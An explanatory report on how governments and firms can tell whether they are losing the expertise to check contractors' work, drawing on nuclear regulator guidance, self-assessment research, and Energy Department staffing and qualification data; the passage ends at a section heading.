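# How an organization can detect that it is losing the competence to oversee others' work

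## Why can an organization lose the ability to check work without noticing?

Governments and companies pay outsiders to do much of their technical work. A defense ministry buys aircraft it could not design, and a nuclear operator hires engineering firms to analyze the safety of its reactor. Recently, organizations have also begun to give such work to AI systems. Someone in the organization still has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. Oversight competence is the ability to judge whether work done by another person or a machine is correct and fit for use.

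A smart buyer, usually called an intelligent customer in Britain, is an organization that can specify, supervise, evaluate and accept the work it pays others to do. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds the operators of nuclear sites to this standard. According to its guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), the customer must know where and when it needs work done, write the specification, choose suitable standards, keep control while the contractor works, and then evaluate the result and accept it or send it back. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) adds that the customer must own the outputs. Only one or two of these requirements look like checking, but the others draw on the same knowledge. For example, an operator that cannot tell when it needs a stress analysis will not order one, so it will have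 no analysis to check.

In an invented example, an agency owns a steel platform that supports a water tank. Its contractor calculates a peak stress of 120 megapascals in the main beam, against an allowable 165. The arithmetic is right, but the contractor has assumed that the ends of the beam are rigidly clamped, when the bolted joints on site let them rotate. For an evenly loaded beam, this raises the peak bending moment from wL²/12 to wL²/8, where w is the load per meter and L is the length. The true peak stress is therefore 50% higher, at 180 megapascals, which is over the limit. An engineer who has designed such joints would ask early on how the ends are held. A reviewer without that experience confirms only that the load matches the specification, that 120 is less than 165 and that the right person signed, and then approves the calculation.

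### How the loss hides itself

A reviewer can see that a contractor's beam calculation is wrong only if they know what the contractor should have known. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on how doctors assess themselves, notes that in most domains the knowledge needed to monitor one's work is the same as, or close to, the knowledge needed to do it. So a reviewer who lacks that knowledge doesn't notice the gap, and the calculation looks fine to them. A reviewer who misses an error and one who correctly finds none both record an approval with no comments. If reviewers raise fewer queries every year, the contractor may be improving or the reviewers may be getting worse, and the organization can't tell which from the record alone.

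Meanwhile, as an agency does less work itself, more of what its managers know about their own projects comes from the contractor's progress reports, test results and explanations. Much of this material is accurate, so the managers feel well informed. The agency can also hire another firm to check the work. The National Research Council's *Outsourcing Management Functions for the Acquisition of Federal Facilities* (2000) noted that agencies may contract out reviews of structural integrity and may hire firms to advise on whether bidders are capable. A second firm might well catch the rotating joints, but someone in the agency still has to choose that firm and decide what to do when the two firms disagree. Government Executive's *Agencies turn to contractors to acquire new buildings* (2001) reported the Council's conclusion that agencies could outsource the management of building projects only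 if they kept enough expertise in-house to oversee the contractors.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that the quality of people's work tracks their competence fairly closely when they work without tools, but a novice with an AI system can produce something that looks like an expert's work. A manager who judges staff by the reviews they write then loses a source of information that used to be roughly reliable.

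The errors that would expose this loss tend to appear late. The National Research Council observed that mistakes made in early planning usually end up in the finished building, as badly allocated space or undersized equipment. By then the people who approved the plan may have moved on, and whoever uses or maintains the building has to deal with the consequences. Some errors never surface. Common structural steel yields at around 250 megapascals, so the overstressed beam would probably stand for years, until corrosion or a heavier load used up the margin. In the meantime, the fact that it was still standing would look like evidence that the review was sound.

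When failures happen, their causes are hard to separate. ONR lists events that decisions about using and managing contractors directly contributed to, including problems in building reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. These events show that the stakes are high, but we can't tell from the list how much of the trouble came from buyers who could no longer judge the work and how much came from buyers who could judge it but were in a hurry.

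The damage from departures is harder to notice. The engineer who knew to ask about the joints probably never wrote the question down, because it seemed obvious. Her successor inherits only the files, and nobody who remains can say what is missing. Wong, Horn and colleagues (2000), in *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart*, examined departures from the Army Research Laboratory between fiscal years 1993 and 1997. About 65 percent were voluntary, retirements included, and only 8 percent were removals or layoffs. They took this as a sign that many of those who left may have been highly qualified, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody had measured what those people knew. They also found that none of the Army's 27 research and development achievement awards for 1996 went to someone for being an outstanding smart buyer.

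An organization can also lose this competence without anyone deciding to give it up. ONR warns its inspectors that an established operator's use of contractors may have grown without a coherent policy. In that case, nobody ever had to ask what the organization would no longer be able to do.

### What people know about their own competence

The best-known psychology paper on this problem in individuals is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In four studies, Cornell undergraduates took tests of humor, logic or grammar and then estimated how they had done compared with their peers. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. On one 20-question logic test, the weakest students also overestimated their raw scores, guessing an average of 14.2 correct answers when they had 9.6.

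A follow-up to the grammar study used a task closer to oversight. Several weeks after the test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 weakest and 19 strongest students and had each of them grade five other students' papers. The strong students' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. The weak students did not lower their opinion of their own answers after seeing better ones.

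In the last study, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles, and a random half then read a short training packet on how to solve such puzzles. The weakest quarter had solved 0.3 puzzles on average. Those who read the packet lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The weak students discovered how badly they had done by learning how to solve the puzzles, which makes it hard to identify incompetence first and train people afterwards.

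Critics have long argued that the Dunning–Kruger pattern is largely a statistical artifact. A test score reflects both skill and luck, so the lowest scorers include a disproportionate number of unlucky people. Bad luck lowered their scores but not their self-estimates, which therefore look inflated. This is regression to the mean. Vague self-knowledge has a similar effect. If everyone, skilled or not, guesses somewhere around the 60th percentile, people at the 12th will appear very overconfident and people at the 90th too modest, even though they have equal insight into their own ability. The limits of the scale also matter, because someone near zero has little room to guess too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, collected exam predictions from 665 students in Moscow and fitted them closely with a model that contained only the true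 mark, random error and the bounds of the scale.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone cannot explain why training changed the weak students' estimates of how they had done on a test they had already taken. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a more careful experiment, reported in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 students and graduates one set of visual puzzles to measure skill and a separate set to measure self-knowledge, which removes the main source of regression, and asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle in the second set. The familiar pattern of overestimation appeared, but it was explained by differences in performance rather than insight. Weak performers were less confident than strong ones. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability that correlated at 0.67 with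 skill at the puzzles. McIntosh and colleagues attributed this to poorer information about the puzzles, since they found no sign that weak performers were worse at monitoring themselves with the information they had.

The effect is still disputed. A reply in The Psychologist defended it, citing among other work a 2021 study in which the people least able to tell fake news from real showed little awareness of their failures. Hiller showed that one influential null result probably came from how the experimenters recoded people's answers. Whether or not weak performers overrate themselves, in both sides' data they are worse at telling good answers from bad. This matters more for oversight than the disputed part, because reviewers need that skill.

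Early findings on whether AI users overestimate their performance are mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports two preregistered studies, of 246 and 452 people, in which participants solved law-school admission problems with or without a language model. In the first, those who had the model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, and the usual gap in self-knowledge between strong and weak performers shrank or vanished. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) studied 704 people in five groups, four of which had access to AI. All five groups, by contrast, slightly underestimated their scores on a final test, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The tasks differed, so the results need not conflict. Judging work produced with help may be harder than predicting one's own test score.

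### From individuals to organizations

None of these experiments followed people as they lost a skill, and none studied an organization. The students at the bottom of the grammar test had presumably never been good at grammar, whereas an agency in decline once had the competence and may still have the manuals, job titles and reputation that went with it. An agency also has no single self-estimate to compare with a score, and its reviewers may have doubts that never reach the manager who signs off on the work. In the puzzle results, weak performers reported lower confidence when asked about each answer. If that holds for technical reviewers, their doubts are worth collecting.

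Organizations also have advantages, since they can hire outsiders, compare records over decades and spread a task over many people. ONR treats intelligent customer capability as a property of the whole organization, usually spread across a number of trained individuals, so one weak reviewer need not destroy it. But if only one person understands the joints, the organization can lose the capability when that person resigns.

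The limit on information does carry over. If nobody in the agency knows that the joints rotate, honest reflection will not reveal the problem. Reading a good contractor's work will not necessarily help either, just as reading better papers did not help the weak students. Kruger and Dunning also noted that people overestimate themselves only where they know enough to think they can produce an answer; hardly anyone imagines they can translate Slovenian proverbs. By analogy, an agency that still has a few engineers and a working approval process is more at risk than one with no engineers, which probably knows that it needs help.

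### Kinds of evidence

An organization in this position needs evidence that does not depend on the judgment being tested. A proxy indicator measures something associated with competence, such as the number of engineers on the staff. In a direct test, overseers do or check a piece of work whose right answer the tester already knows, such as a beam calculation with the wrong end conditions. Proxies take less effort, and an organization can often compute them from records it already keeps, but they can stop tracking competence. ONR tells its inspectors that covering every role is not enough, because the people in post must realistically be able to carry out the roles to the required standard.

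A cracked beam is unambiguous evidence, but it is a lagging indicator, which appears only after harm has occurred and so too late to protect the platform. A growing share of calculations approved without a single question is a leading indicator. It would appear before the harm, but it has innocent explanations.

Finally, the ability to do a piece of work differs from the ability to check it. ONR does not insist that an operator be able to perform a contractor's detailed analysis, but the operator must be able to confirm that the method is appropriate and the data and assumptions are correct, understand the limits of the result, and challenge it. Kruger and Dunning illustrate the same difference with basketball coaches who cannot dunk, although they thought it was much smaller in fields like logic, where knowing the rules is most of the skill. Stress analysis falls between these cases, because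 software does the computing but choosing the end conditions requires knowledge.

Others doubt that people can stay able to check work for long if they don't also do it. *Stop Outsourcing Know-How*, an opinion column in Government Executive, argued that engineers become competent by doing the work, not by watching. Wong and colleagues expected government scientists who only monitor contractors to steadily lose the ability to do the work, but their survey gives this view only modest support. They asked 55 Army acquisition staff what makes a good smart buyer, and no factor clearly stood out. General engineering experience ranked first and industrial experience last, with recent hands-on research and education in between. The survey collected opinions and did not measure anyone's performance.

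The two positions are compatible if people check work using experience they gained earlier by doing it themselves. In that case, an agency that tests only whether its staff can run the analysis may fail people who would have caught the rotating joints. If it instead tests only whether they can check the analysis, it may get good results for years from engineers who learned the trade before the outsourcing began, and learn nothing about who will replace them.

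## Do counts and ratios of technical staff reveal lost competence?

The number of technical staff is the easiest proxy for competence to obtain, because it is already in the payroll records. A count means little without a measure of how much work there is to oversee, so auditors and managers usually turn it into a ratio. The US Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management illustrates how such ratios behave. It is responsible for cleaning up 15 sites contaminated by nuclear weapons production and energy research, and it pays contractors to do nearly all of the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *DOE Contracting* (2026) that about 95% of the office's $8 billion annual budget goes to contracting and that its contractors employ more than 25,000 people. Within two years, the office lost a third of its own staff, who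 oversee those contractors, and GAO examined it before and after the loss.

### What each ratio takes for granted

The most direct ratio compares the number of overseers with the number of contractor employees, such as one overseer for every 40 employees. Anyone who relies on it assumes that there is more to check when the contractor employs more people. But a thousand people moving soil may need less technical review than a dozen designing a plant to treat radioactive liquid.

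Contract dollars per overseer handles that problem somewhat better, because complicated work tends to cost more, but it also changes with prices. The US highway construction cost index rose 57% between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2023, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Strengthening America's Economic Dynamism* (2024). At a highway department whose costs followed the index, contract dollars per overseer would have risen by more than half even with the same engineers and the same number of miles resurfaced.

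A vacancy rate is the share of posts that are unfilled. It is only as accurate as the number of posts the organization says it needs. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) reports that Oak Ridge in Tennessee had 13 facility representatives, who monitor the safety of a contractor's operations on site. Officials there said a staffing analysis indicated a need for 30 to 36. If the site listed only 13 posts, its vacancy rate would be zero, but measured against the analysis it would be 57% to 64%.

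Managers also track the share of staff near retirement, hoping to predict a loss of competence. They have to assume that people who can retire will, and that those people know things their younger colleagues don't.

### The cleanup office's vacancy rate

The office had 1,272 federal staff at the end of fiscal 2023 and 856 at the end of fiscal 2025, a drop of 33%, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). In fiscal 2025 alone, 409 people left, 312 of them through a deferred resignation program that gave them several months of paid leave first. GAO reported an overall vacancy rate of 45%, based on the 1,515 full-time employees the office said in 2023 that it needed.

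An office that needs 1,515 people and has 856 is 659 short, or 43.5%, which is slightly below the 45% vacancy rate. GAO's figures for separate occupations suggest why, because those rates equal vacancies divided by staff plus vacancies. The office had 174 general engineers and 179 vacancies for general engineers, and 179 ÷ (174 + 179) gives GAO's rate of 51%. The same formula reproduces the rates for nuclear engineers (23 of 42, or 55%) and physical scientists (51 of 168, or 30%). If the auditors also used it for the whole office, a rate of 45% implies about 700 vacancies. *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup* (Acharya, 2026) similarly puts the office "nearly 700 short" of its need.

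But 856 people and 700 vacancies make 1,556 posts, about 40 more than the stated need. The 2023 total was also too high, by 20, with 1,272 staff and 263 vacancies making 1,535 posts. Energy Department officials told GAO that the personnel database was slow to process departures. The staff count dated from October 7 and the vacancy count from October 16, so some people who had just left were presumably counted as staff while their posts were counted as vacant. The same lag could explain the excess in 2025, though nobody has confirmed it.

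The choice of staffing need matters far more than a difference of a point and a half, and the office is now reconsidering its own. *GAO: Staffing problems continue to plague DOE-EM* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the office is proposing a level of 950 full-time employees. That number comes from a single trade report and is not in GAO's summary, but it fits what Tim Walsh, the head of the office, told a conference in March 2026. *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* (Barber, 2026) reported that Walsh expected to hire 90 to 100 people in connection with a reorganization, which would raise the staff from 856 to about 950.

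Under the new standard of 950 people, the office's 856 staff would leave 94 vacancies, or 9.9%, compared with 45% under the old standard. The new rate would also be lower than the 17% of 2023, when the office had 416 more people. The office plans to hire 174 people in fiscal 2026. Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that those hires would still leave a third of the posts empty under the old standard. Under the new one, they would put the office 80 people over its need if no one else left.

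A lower need for staff would be reasonable if there were less work to oversee. But officials told GAO that, as of March 2026, they did not plan to change the scope of the work to match the number of staff.

The overall rate also hides large differences between occupations. The number of nuclear engineers fell from 36 to 19, and their vacancy rate rose from 12% to 55%. Even these narrower rates depend on how vacancies are classified. In 2023 the office listed 95 vacancies under general engineering, but either an engineer or a physical scientist could have filled about 55 of them. GAO counted all 95 as engineering posts, which gave vacancy rates of 27% for engineers and 7% for physical scientists. Had it counted the 55 as science posts, the rates would have been 14% and 29%.

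At the end of fiscal 2023, 44% of the staff were due to become eligible to retire by 2030. Two years later, the share had fallen to 35% and the number of people from 563 to 299, most likely because many of the older staff had already left. An organization that tracked only the percentage could have mistaken this loss for a reduced risk.

### Hanford before and after

The Hanford nuclear site in Washington State has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* reports that its federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. About 13,000 people, most of them contractors and subcontractors, hold security badges for the site, and the department spends nearly $3 billion a year on the cleanup. The table compares the number of badge holders and the annual spending with both staff counts. It makes the same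 comparison for the whole office, which has 25,000 contractor employees and roughly $7.6 billion of contracts.

| | Federal staff | Badge holders or contractor employees per federal employee | Spending per federal employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, before | 305 | 43 | about $10 million |
| Hanford, after | 209 | 62 | about $14 million |
| Whole office, end of fiscal 2023 | 1,272 | 20 | about $6 million |
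| Whole office, end of fiscal 2025 | 856 | 29 | about $9 million |

Both Hanford ratios necessarily rise by the same 46%, because only the number of federal staff changes, so quoting both adds no evidence. Hanford's higher ratio also does not prove that its oversight is worse than elsewhere, because badge holders are a broader group than contractor employees and the whole-office figures include headquarters staff.

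News reports described the same loss in different ways. Ninety-six departures out of 305 is 31%, but Cary gives 37%, which matches 96 divided by 257, the average of the staff numbers before and after. The same method would explain why the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *Nearly 100 fed staff left Hanford in 2025* (2026) gave the office's 409 departures as 38% of its workforce. Hanford's vacancy rate is 46%, with 175 posts open and 209 filled. These percentages are all correct, but a reported loss of 31% at one site and 37% at another could be the same loss calculated differently.

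The harder problem is deciding who counts as an overseer. The table counts every federal employee, including lawyers and accountants. In 2023 the office classed 937 of its 1,272 staff as mission-critical, but only 467 were engineers, physical scientists or industrial hygienists, based on the occupations GAO lists.

The office also hires support contractors to help its own staff. Officials said these contractors do most of what federal employees do except sign official documents. GAO could not establish how many there were. Headquarters reported 275 in total, while the sites reported 789.5. For Hanford alone, headquarters reported 11 and the site 202. If support contractors count as overseers, Hanford had about 41 badge holders per overseer before the cuts by headquarters' figure, and 26 by the site's. An organization that doesn't know how many people help it oversee its contractors can't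 compute this ratio, which is perhaps more worrying than a bad ratio.

### Do staffing numbers predict results?

Some evidence ties short staffing to harm at the cleanup office. Energy Department investigators named insufficient nuclear safety management and staffing as a cause of accidents at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, including a fire and a radiation leak. GAO also cites a 2023 assessment which found that a lack of staff led the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to inspect safety systems less often than department guidance required. But investigators would also find short staffing at some sites that had no accident, so testing whether staffing predicts results requires comparing many buyers of similar work.

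Every US state pays contractors to resurface roads, so states' staffing and costs can be compared. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) surveyed state transportation officials and road builders nationwide and matched their answers to the costs of individual projects. According to Brookings' summary of the results, *Why does building and maintaining highways in the US cost so much?*, one standard deviation more transportation staff per resident was associated with 16% lower costs, and one standard deviation more use of consultants with 20% higher costs. *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow, 2026) restated the staffing result as 26% lower costs for one more employee per 1,000 residents, though with wide variation across states.

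Staff quality seemed to matter too. SSTI's *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs* (2023) described an earlier draft in which costs per mile were almost 30% higher in states whose staff were rated neutral than in states whose staff were rated moderately high.

These are correlations across 50 states. A badly run state might have both few engineers and expensive roads, without one causing the other. The quality ratings have a further weakness, since the people who gave them already knew how their projects had turned out.

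In *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (2025), the same researchers, Liscow, Slattery and Nober, studied California's transportation department, Caltrans, which has 7,000 engineers in 12 districts. They predicted each engineer's pay and benefits from job title and year, which explained over 80% of the variation, and used the difference between actual and predicted pay and benefits as a measure of quality. They reasoned that engineers win raises through experience, performance and investment in their skills. They then compared the costs of about 1,700 projects, adjusting for district and year and, in the fuller versions, for project type and length, county and route.

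When the engineer in charge of the whole project was one standard deviation better on this measure, the cost per mile was about 11% lower. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile cut costs by 14%, or $384,000 on the median project. The quality of the engineer who supervised construction reduced overruns but had no clear relationship with total cost. Liscow and colleagues think planning and bidding decisions fix much of the cost before construction starts. This fits the idea of a smart buyer, who needs technical knowledge to specify the work as well as to check it.

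Weaker engineers might have been running harder projects, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers argue that Caltrans tends to give harder projects to stronger engineers, in which case the true effect would be larger than their estimate. Leftover pay is still a rough measure of skill, and some of it may reflect seniority.

Their second test is closer to the staffing ratios. They compared the share of engineers who retired in each district each year, across 228 district-years, with the results of projects awarded that year. For each extra percentage point of engineers retiring, average project costs rose by 4.3% and projects took about 12 days longer. The added cost was about six times what the department saved in salaries and benefits. For the median project, the cost increase was only 2.3% and not statistically significant, so a few expensive projects may account for much of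 the average increase.

This design is better than the comparison of states because each district serves as its own baseline and many engineers retire soon after reaching the pension age. It still can't rule out that a bad year in a district drives people to retire. More importantly for oversight competence, a retirement removes both an engineer's labor and their knowledge, and Liscow and colleagues list both losses as possible causes. New recruits will help fairly soon if the remaining engineers are merely overworked, but they may not help for years if nobody left in the district knows how to question a contractor's plan. The result for project leaders is harder to attribute to workload because it compares engineers doing the same job.

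All of these studies measure cost and delay, not whether engineers caught a contractor's mistakes. An engineer who accepts road surfacing that is too thin may even appear to keep costs down for a while.

### When a count is informative

A sharp fall in staff deserves attention even if nobody knows the right number. When a third of the overseers leave and the work stays the same, those who remain must each check more or check less carefully. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO had found reduced oversight at the National Nuclear Security Administration, another part of the Energy Department, after it too lost staff. According to Cary, the department also shifted some cleanup tasks to site contractors so that work could continue with fewer federal employees.

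Counts are also useful when they get close to zero, because the problem is then clear without a test of competence. In 2023, the Carlsbad office, which oversees the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, had four posts for facility representatives. Three were empty, and the one person in post was already eligible to retire. By the time of the 2026 audit, all of the posts were vacant, Government Executive reported. The office-wide vacancy rate would not have revealed this shortage. Nor would it reveal the 13 posts at Hanford that GAO described as single points of failure, where no other employee could do the job. A list of tasks that only one person can perform is more useful than a ratio for finding such posts.

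Staff counts are least reliable for tracking recovery. A recruit improves the vacancy rate on the first day, but according to Barber, Hanford officials said that someone with two to five years at the site can still count as a new hire. They also said that project directors may need up to ten years to qualify for certain projects. The department keeps separate qualification records for this reason. A count can also miss competence that is present. In 2023, one small office in New York had no federal facility representatives, but two retired federal employees with the right qualifications did every safety review as contractors, traveling from Idaho and Virginia for three weeks at a time. GAO noted that site officials did not think this arrangement could last.

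After the 2026 audit, a department spokesperson told Government Executive that the cleanup office "remains fully equipped with the expertise necessary" for its critical projects. Neither the vacancy rate nor a return to the old staffing level can settle whether that is true. In their reports for 2021 and 2022, the Hanford and Idaho field offices judged that their contractors had effective systems for finding and fixing their own problems, but GAO found that neither office had defined "effective" or set criteria for it. A later review by the Hanford contractor itself found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of 33 sampled issues in the two most serious categories, even though Hanford had more than 300 federal staff at the time.

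## Do qualification records show that staff can do the checking?

The Energy Department's qualification records, unlike a headcount, distinguish overseers who have passed the examinations for their jobs from those still in training. The department set up the qualification system after years of criticism from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small federal agency that advises it on safety at nuclear weapons production and cleanup sites.

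### How the system began

In its *Recommendation 93-3 to the Secretary of Energy* (1993), the Board warned that the department's scientific and technical expertise was declining. It considered the difficulty of attracting and keeping qualified people the most important problem affecting safety at these sites.

The Board attached excerpts from a decade of earlier reports and letters. In 1987 a National Research Council committee concluded that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns, partly because the contractors were much stronger technically. In 1991 the Secretary of Energy wrote to the President that many of the department's managers and employees lacked the knowledge and skills to do their jobs. So the department's leaders already knew something was wrong. But the excerpts contain expert opinions, with no counts or test results, so nobody could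 use them to tell which offices were weakest or whether they were improving. Among other measures, the Board suggested that the department determine what education and experience its senior technical posts required, and then evaluate the people in them.

Three years later, *The DOE Technical Personnel Problem* (Crawford, 1996), a Board report, found that the shortage of qualified people was still serious. Many sites had no certified specialists in radiation protection, and the department often failed to act as a "demanding customer" of its contractors, which is close to the idea of a smart buyer. Crawford explained the shortage by pointing to managers, many of whom did not think a strong technical education was essential and often chose minimally qualified candidates over outstanding ones when hiring. If Crawford was right, more money for hiring would not have solved the problem, because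 the managers choosing recruits did not value the technical education that was missing.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked the Department of Energy for a new plan in 1997, and the department submitted one in May 1998, according to the department's closing report. A panel of senior managers took charge of what became the Federal Technical Capability Program. Each site analyzed its workforce and listed the technical capabilities it had to keep to operate safely, the Department of Energy (1999) told the Board. That November, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1999) agreed that the department had met every commitment in the plan. But Szen's short history of the program records that the Board raised continuing concerns from 2004, after the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. Completing the plan did not settle whether the department's staff could oversee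 the contractors.

### How an overseer qualifies

The Department of Energy's *Federal Technical Capability Program* (2017) sets out the process in detail. This order applies to federal technical employees whose guidance or oversight could affect the safe operation of a defense nuclear facility. It exempts contractors, including those who help federal staff with oversight.

Candidates work through a list of competencies. Some are basic, such as radiation protection, while others belong to a discipline such as mechanical engineering or to the particular site. For each one, a supervisor or a designated qualifying official gives a written or oral test, watches the candidate do a task, or accepts earlier education or experience as equivalent. The office then makes a final evaluation by one or more of four methods:

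- a written exam with a pass mark of 80%
- an oral exam
- a walk-through of a facility with a qualifying official
- an evaluation of work the candidate has completed, such as earlier reviews

The process normally takes 18 months. The rules are stricter for senior technical safety managers, who have authority over decisions that affect nuclear safety. They must pass the written exam and either the oral exam or the walk-through, and they must requalify every five years unless they are in a continuing training program. Facility representatives follow a separate standard. Most other overseers "should" maintain their proficiency through training, but the 2017 order sets no general deadline for them to requalify. A revised order, *DOE O 426.1B, Department of Energy Federal Technical Capabilities* (Yarrington, 2020), has since replaced it.

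Parts of this process test competence directly. An experienced engineer who walks through a plant with a candidate, asking how the ventilation could fail, learns a good deal about them. But most of that is left out of the official record, which consists of completed qualification cards. The Department of Energy's *General Technical Base (GTB) Qualification Standard* (2026), which covers the basic knowledge that all these overseers need, requires candidates to perform each practical task satisfactorily only once. If they fall short, the official may have them repeat it, and only the successful attempt has to be recorded. This is a sensible way to train people, but a record kept this way doesn't show whether someone needed one attempt or four.

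Much of the basic knowledge concerns rules, and candidates must discuss the purpose, scope and applicability of many directives. Overseers need to know the rules, and the standards for each discipline go further into the engineering. But a candidate could describe the rules for approving a structural calculation perfectly and still not think to ask how the ends of the beam are held. The standard also requires candidates to discuss "the four types of ionizing and non-ionizing radiation", which it lists as alpha, beta, gamma and X-rays, although all four are ionizing. The error is probably harmless, but the panel that approves these standards missed it.

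The program also depends on enough competent people to examine the newcomers. In *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022), the Board's staff found a shortage of qualifying officials and mentors. If today's officials know less than their predecessors did, they may pass weaker candidates without realizing it, and the completed cards will look the same as before. A Department of Energy survey of participants includes a question about how well prepared they feel to do oversight. The answers may help improve the courses, but they are only self-assessments.

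### What the department counted in December 2010

The Department of Energy combines these individual records into a quarterly table. Its *Federal Technical Capability Program 2009-2010 Biennial Report* (2011) includes the table for December 2010. The table counts capabilities, such as criticality safety at a given site, so one person can account for more than one.

The department needed 1,716 capabilities. Fully qualified staff supplied 1,231 of them. Another 347 had someone in post who was not yet fully qualified, including 44 whose holders were overdue to qualify or requalify. The remaining 138 had nobody. The department calculated three percentages from these numbers:

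- Staff in post: (1,231 + 347) ÷ 1,716 = 92%
- Fully qualified: 1,231 ÷ 1,716 = 72%
- Qualified or on schedule to qualify: (1,231 + 347 − 44) ÷ 1,716 = 89%

The department set a goal of 80% for the last of these measures and plotted it as the overall trend. The department was well above that goal, even though the share of fully qualified staff was below 80%. The table compares the measures at several offices.

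| Office | Capabilities needed | Fully qualified | Not yet qualified (overdue) | Unfilled | Fully qualified, % | Qualified or on schedule, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | 1,716 | 1,231 | 347 (44) | 138 | 72% | 89% |
| Cleanup office headquarters | 79 | 35 | 43 (7) | 1 | 44% | 90% |
| Portsmouth/Paducah | 25 | 14 | 11 (0) | 0 | 56% | 100% |
| Carlsbad | 16 | 14 | 2 (0) | 0 | 88% | 100% |
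| Idaho | 134 | 130 | 2 (0) | 2 | 97% | 99% |

At the cleanup office's headquarters, only 35 of the 79 capabilities (44%) had a fully qualified person, but the office beat the goal by ten points because the department also counted trainees who were on schedule. If the qualified people for all 35 had left on the same day and recruits had replaced them and begun training, the fully qualified share would have dropped to zero. The headline figure would still have been 90% (71 of 79), and it could have stayed there for about 18 months, until the recruits' deadlines began to pass.

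The headline figure can also hide an improvement. Fully qualified staff supplied 66% of capabilities (1,118 of 1,694) at the end of 2009 and 72% a year later, but the share qualified or on schedule stayed between 89% and 90%.

The headline figure counts trainees, so it shows little about who can check a contractor's work today. Counting them is reasonable for a manager planning the next few years, because the figure is a fair forecast of qualified staff if the trainees pass and nobody leaves in the meantime. The figure also depends on the schedules, which line managers set. The Portsmouth/Paducah office scored 100% while noting that it had put a different qualification, for project directors, ahead of this one.

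The department published all three percentages, so anyone who read the whole table could see the difference. But its text wrongly described all 347 capabilities as on schedule, then listed the 44 overdue ones as though they were separate. This double-counting makes the categories add up to 1,760, which is 44 more than the total. The records could also make staff look worse than they were. Of two overdue cases at Savannah River, one lacked only a final signature and the other only an exam.

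Like a vacancy rate, all three percentages depend on what each office says it needs. Carlsbad had no unfilled capabilities in December 2010. But after the 2014 radiation leak at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, investigators recommended 95 employees for the office, according to the Board's staff. The department later decided that 75 would be enough. The office may have deteriorated in the three years before the accident, and the 16 capabilities covered only part of its work. Still, its nearly perfect qualification record did not show that it might need more people.

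### Filled posts and qualified people in 2022

The 2022 review has more recent figures, collected that May. They cover facility representatives and safety system oversight staff, who check that contractors maintain equipment meant to prevent accidents or limit their effects. The percentages appear to be shares of the posts each office needed. Some sites have separate offices for cleanup and for the weapons work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

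| Office | Facility representatives: filled | Facility representatives: qualified | Safety system oversight: filled | Safety system oversight: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, River Protection | 56% | 19% | with Richland | with Richland |
| Hanford, Richland | 75% | 56% | 83% | 67% |
| Los Alamos, NNSA | 79% | 21% | 80% | 60% |
| Los Alamos, cleanup | 50% | 25% | not applicable | not applicable |
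| Y-12, NNSA | 83% | 33% | 100% | 57% |
| Oak Ridge, cleanup | 100% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Pantex, NNSA | 71% | 29% | 75% | 25% |
| Savannah River, NNSA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Savannah River, cleanup | 86% | 62% | 56% | 33% |

These numbers can't be compared with the 2010 totals, which covered many more kinds of work, so they do not prove a decline. They do show how much a vacancy rate can understate a shortage of qualified staff. Oak Ridge's cleanup office had filled every facility representative post, but fewer than half had a qualified person. At the Los Alamos weapons office, about four in five posts were filled, but about one in five had someone qualified.

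In May 2022, only a third of the safety system oversight posts at Savannah River's cleanup office had a qualified person. A year later, the office had a shortfall in its inspections of safety systems, which ExchangeMonitor's *Tight labor market creates headaches for SRS liquid waste contractor, DOE finds* (2023) attributed to vacancies. In this case at least, the qualification records pointed to an office that was struggling to do enough checking. They don't measure how well its staff did the checks they completed.

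The Board's staff concluded that the department had not clearly documented why its staffing levels were sufficient for effective oversight. Some older staffing plans had started from the number of posts the office was authorized to fill, rather than from the work to be overseen. The NNSA office that oversaw both Y-12 in Tennessee and Pantex in Texas set a better example in 2018, when it based a staffing request on the equipment that needed checking. It asked for a fire protection engineer because Pantex had trouble maintaining and repairing its fire systems and nobody was assigned to oversee them full time.

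### Relying on the contractor's own checks

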